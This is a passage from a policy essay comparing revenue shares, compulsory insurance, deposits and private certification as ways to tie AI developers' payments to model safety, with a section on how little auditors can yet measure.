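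Disclosing each developer's payments would let outsiders check, for example, whether developers that paid more had faster reviews or fewer suspensions. A developer may object that the figures reveal its sales to competitors, but the law could address this by requiring a six-month delay in publication. Politicians might also boast about the total revenue, as Trump does about Intel's share price, and so become more attached to it.

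Congress would need to take particular care in deciding who can sue over licensing decisions. A developer has an obvious reason to challenge a refusal, but the people a dangerous model might harm usually do not know they are at risk until it is too late. If only developers can sue, the authority can avoid the risk of a lawsuit by approving a model. Congress could allow states or a public advocate to challenge approvals, although competitors might then encourage lawsuits to delay a rival's model.

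An expiry date forces the authority to look at a model again after people have found new ways to misuse it. But every renewal also gives the authority a chance to demand more money from a developer that has already built its data centres. The law could solve this by setting separate dates for safety and payment, so that the safety approval might last a year while the payment rate is fixed for ten. Neither date helps much if hospitals and banks already rely on the model, because the authority will then find it hard to let any approval lapse.

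Congress would have to pass all these terms. A tax can go through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the larger one usually required to end a filibuster. Faivre and Cen count this as an advantage of taxing AI. But under Senate rules, terms that have little to do with the budget can be struck from such a bill. Congress might therefore find it easier to pass the revenue share than the safety rules that were supposed to go with it.

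### Insurance, deposits and certification

Compulsory insurance ties payment to risk more directly, because insurers pay for accidents and so have a reason to charge careless companies more. It also helps when a developer could not pay for all the damage it caused, which economists call the judgment-proof problem.

In 2001 Texas required oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond what they could pay themselves, with premiums that depended partly on their safety history, according to the American Economic Association. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that the rule substantially improved small drillers' environmental record and reduced their production. Larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production.

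This is better evidence than any available for a revenue share, because it measures harm as well as spending. The shift towards large companies was an improvement in Texas, but it might not be in AI, where the largest developers also build the most dangerous models. Insurers had seen many drilling accidents and could estimate the cost of another. They have no such record for an AI catastrophe, and a single flaw in a widely used model could cause claims from thousands of customers at once.

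The amount of cover matters as much as the premium. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage. Before the insurer's costs and profit, full cover would cost $2 billion a year, and halving the risk would save the developer $1 billion. If the law required only $10 billion of cover, the premium would be $100 million, and halving the risk would save $50 million.

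A deposit works similarly but needs no insurer. The developer hands over, say, $10 billion, and gets it back with interest after five years unless its model causes a serious incident. No one has to estimate the risk in advance, but newcomers would struggle to raise that much cash.

The American offshore oil industry shows what can happen when a deposit is too small. Companies must plug their wells and remove their platforms when they finish. As of June 2023, the government held about $3.5 billion in bonds (financial guarantees) against clean-up costs of $40 billion to $70 billion, according to GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas*. The bonds covered 5 to 9 per cent of the cost. More than 2,700 wells and 500 platforms were overdue for clean-up, and the safety bureau rarely imposed fines. The government tightened the bonding rule in 2024, but the next administration withdrew it, according to Oil & Gas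 Journal's *When wells go idle*.

A deposit also gives the state a reason to declare an incident, since it can then keep the money. The law should leave that decision to a court and send the money to the victims. The developer has a reason to conceal an incident, since it stands to lose $10 billion. Reducing the loss for incidents it reports promptly would weaken that incentive but not remove it.

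Under Ball's certification proposal, developers could choose to be overseen by private bodies that the government authorises. Those that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing their models. Several bodies would compete, because Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. He includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, which the scheme would certainly need, because the plants in Gujarat could also choose their auditors.

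The state receives no money from this arrangement, so it has no financial reason to certify an unsafe developer. But the protection removes part of the developer's incentive to reduce risk. Before certification, a developer that halves the risk of misuse also halves what it expects to pay in damages. Afterwards, it gains nothing in court by doing better than the standard, and victims may receive no compensation from it. The bargain is good for the public only if the certifiers set a high enough standard. Ball's protection does not cover harm that occurs without user misuse, so the developer still has some reason to take care.

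California considered a similar bargain and dropped it. An early version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against certain civil claims (Pillsbury). Under the version that became law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Audits are voluntary, so a developer's main legal reason to commission one is that a good result might help it in court.

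The table compares what a developer with $100 billion of sales would receive under each tool for halving the 1 per cent risk. It leaves out the developer's own losses from an accident. The public gains $1 billion a year in every row.

| Tool | Reward for halving the risk |
|---|---|
| Revenue share that falls from 15 to 5 per cent | $10 billion if it turns a fail into a pass, otherwise nothing |
| Insurance for the full $200 billion | $1 billion a year, if the insurer notices the improvement |
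| Insurance for $10 billion | $50 million a year, if the insurer notices |
| Deposit of $10 billion | $50 million a year in expected losses |
| Certification that protects against lawsuits | Legal protection if it earns the certificate, but no extra protection if the developer already holds one |

Full insurance is the only tool here whose reward matches the harm avoided, and it is probably the hardest to buy.

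### What auditors can measure in 2026

Almost all these tools depend on somebody measuring how safe a model is. In July 2026, Faivre and Cen still described the technologies for auditing and evaluating AI as "nascent".

Tying payment to safety is difficult partly because tests provide limited statistical evidence. If a model behaves safely in 3,000 independent tests, an auditor can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 similar cases. But millions of people may use the model, and some will try things that no tester thought of. For example, Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 may block the technique it was trained on almost every time, but an auditor cannot infer from that how well it will block a new technique.

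Catastrophic risks are even harder to measure. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer might argue that a model is safe enough to release. In its example, the risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million or higher per year. No practical number of tests could measure a risk that small, so the developer argues instead that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm.

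That argument gets weaker as models improve. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities. They also acknowledged little empirical evidence that safety cases work even in other industries, although most practitioners consider them effective. Researchers have since had two years to improve their methods, but California's timetable suggests that auditing is still immature. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, and the state has until 1 January 2028 to decide what qualifies an auditor for official recognition.

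Weak measurement of safety most undermines a safety-dependent rate and certification, because both reward the developer before anyone knows whether the model is safe. An insurer has the same difficulty setting a premium, but it loses its own money if it guesses wrong. A deposit depends least on measuring safety in advance, though someone still has to establish after an accident that the model caused it. Deposits also do little against a catastrophe so large that $10 billion hardly matters.

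For now, an authority could offer a lower rate to developers that take precautions an auditor can check, such as protecting model files from theft, reporting incidents on time, giving outside testers full access and repairing the faults they find. Developers could treat these as paperwork, and a developer that took all of them could still release a dangerous model. The discount should therefore do no more than cover the cost of the precautions, and the authority should be able to refuse a model even if its developer has earned the discount.
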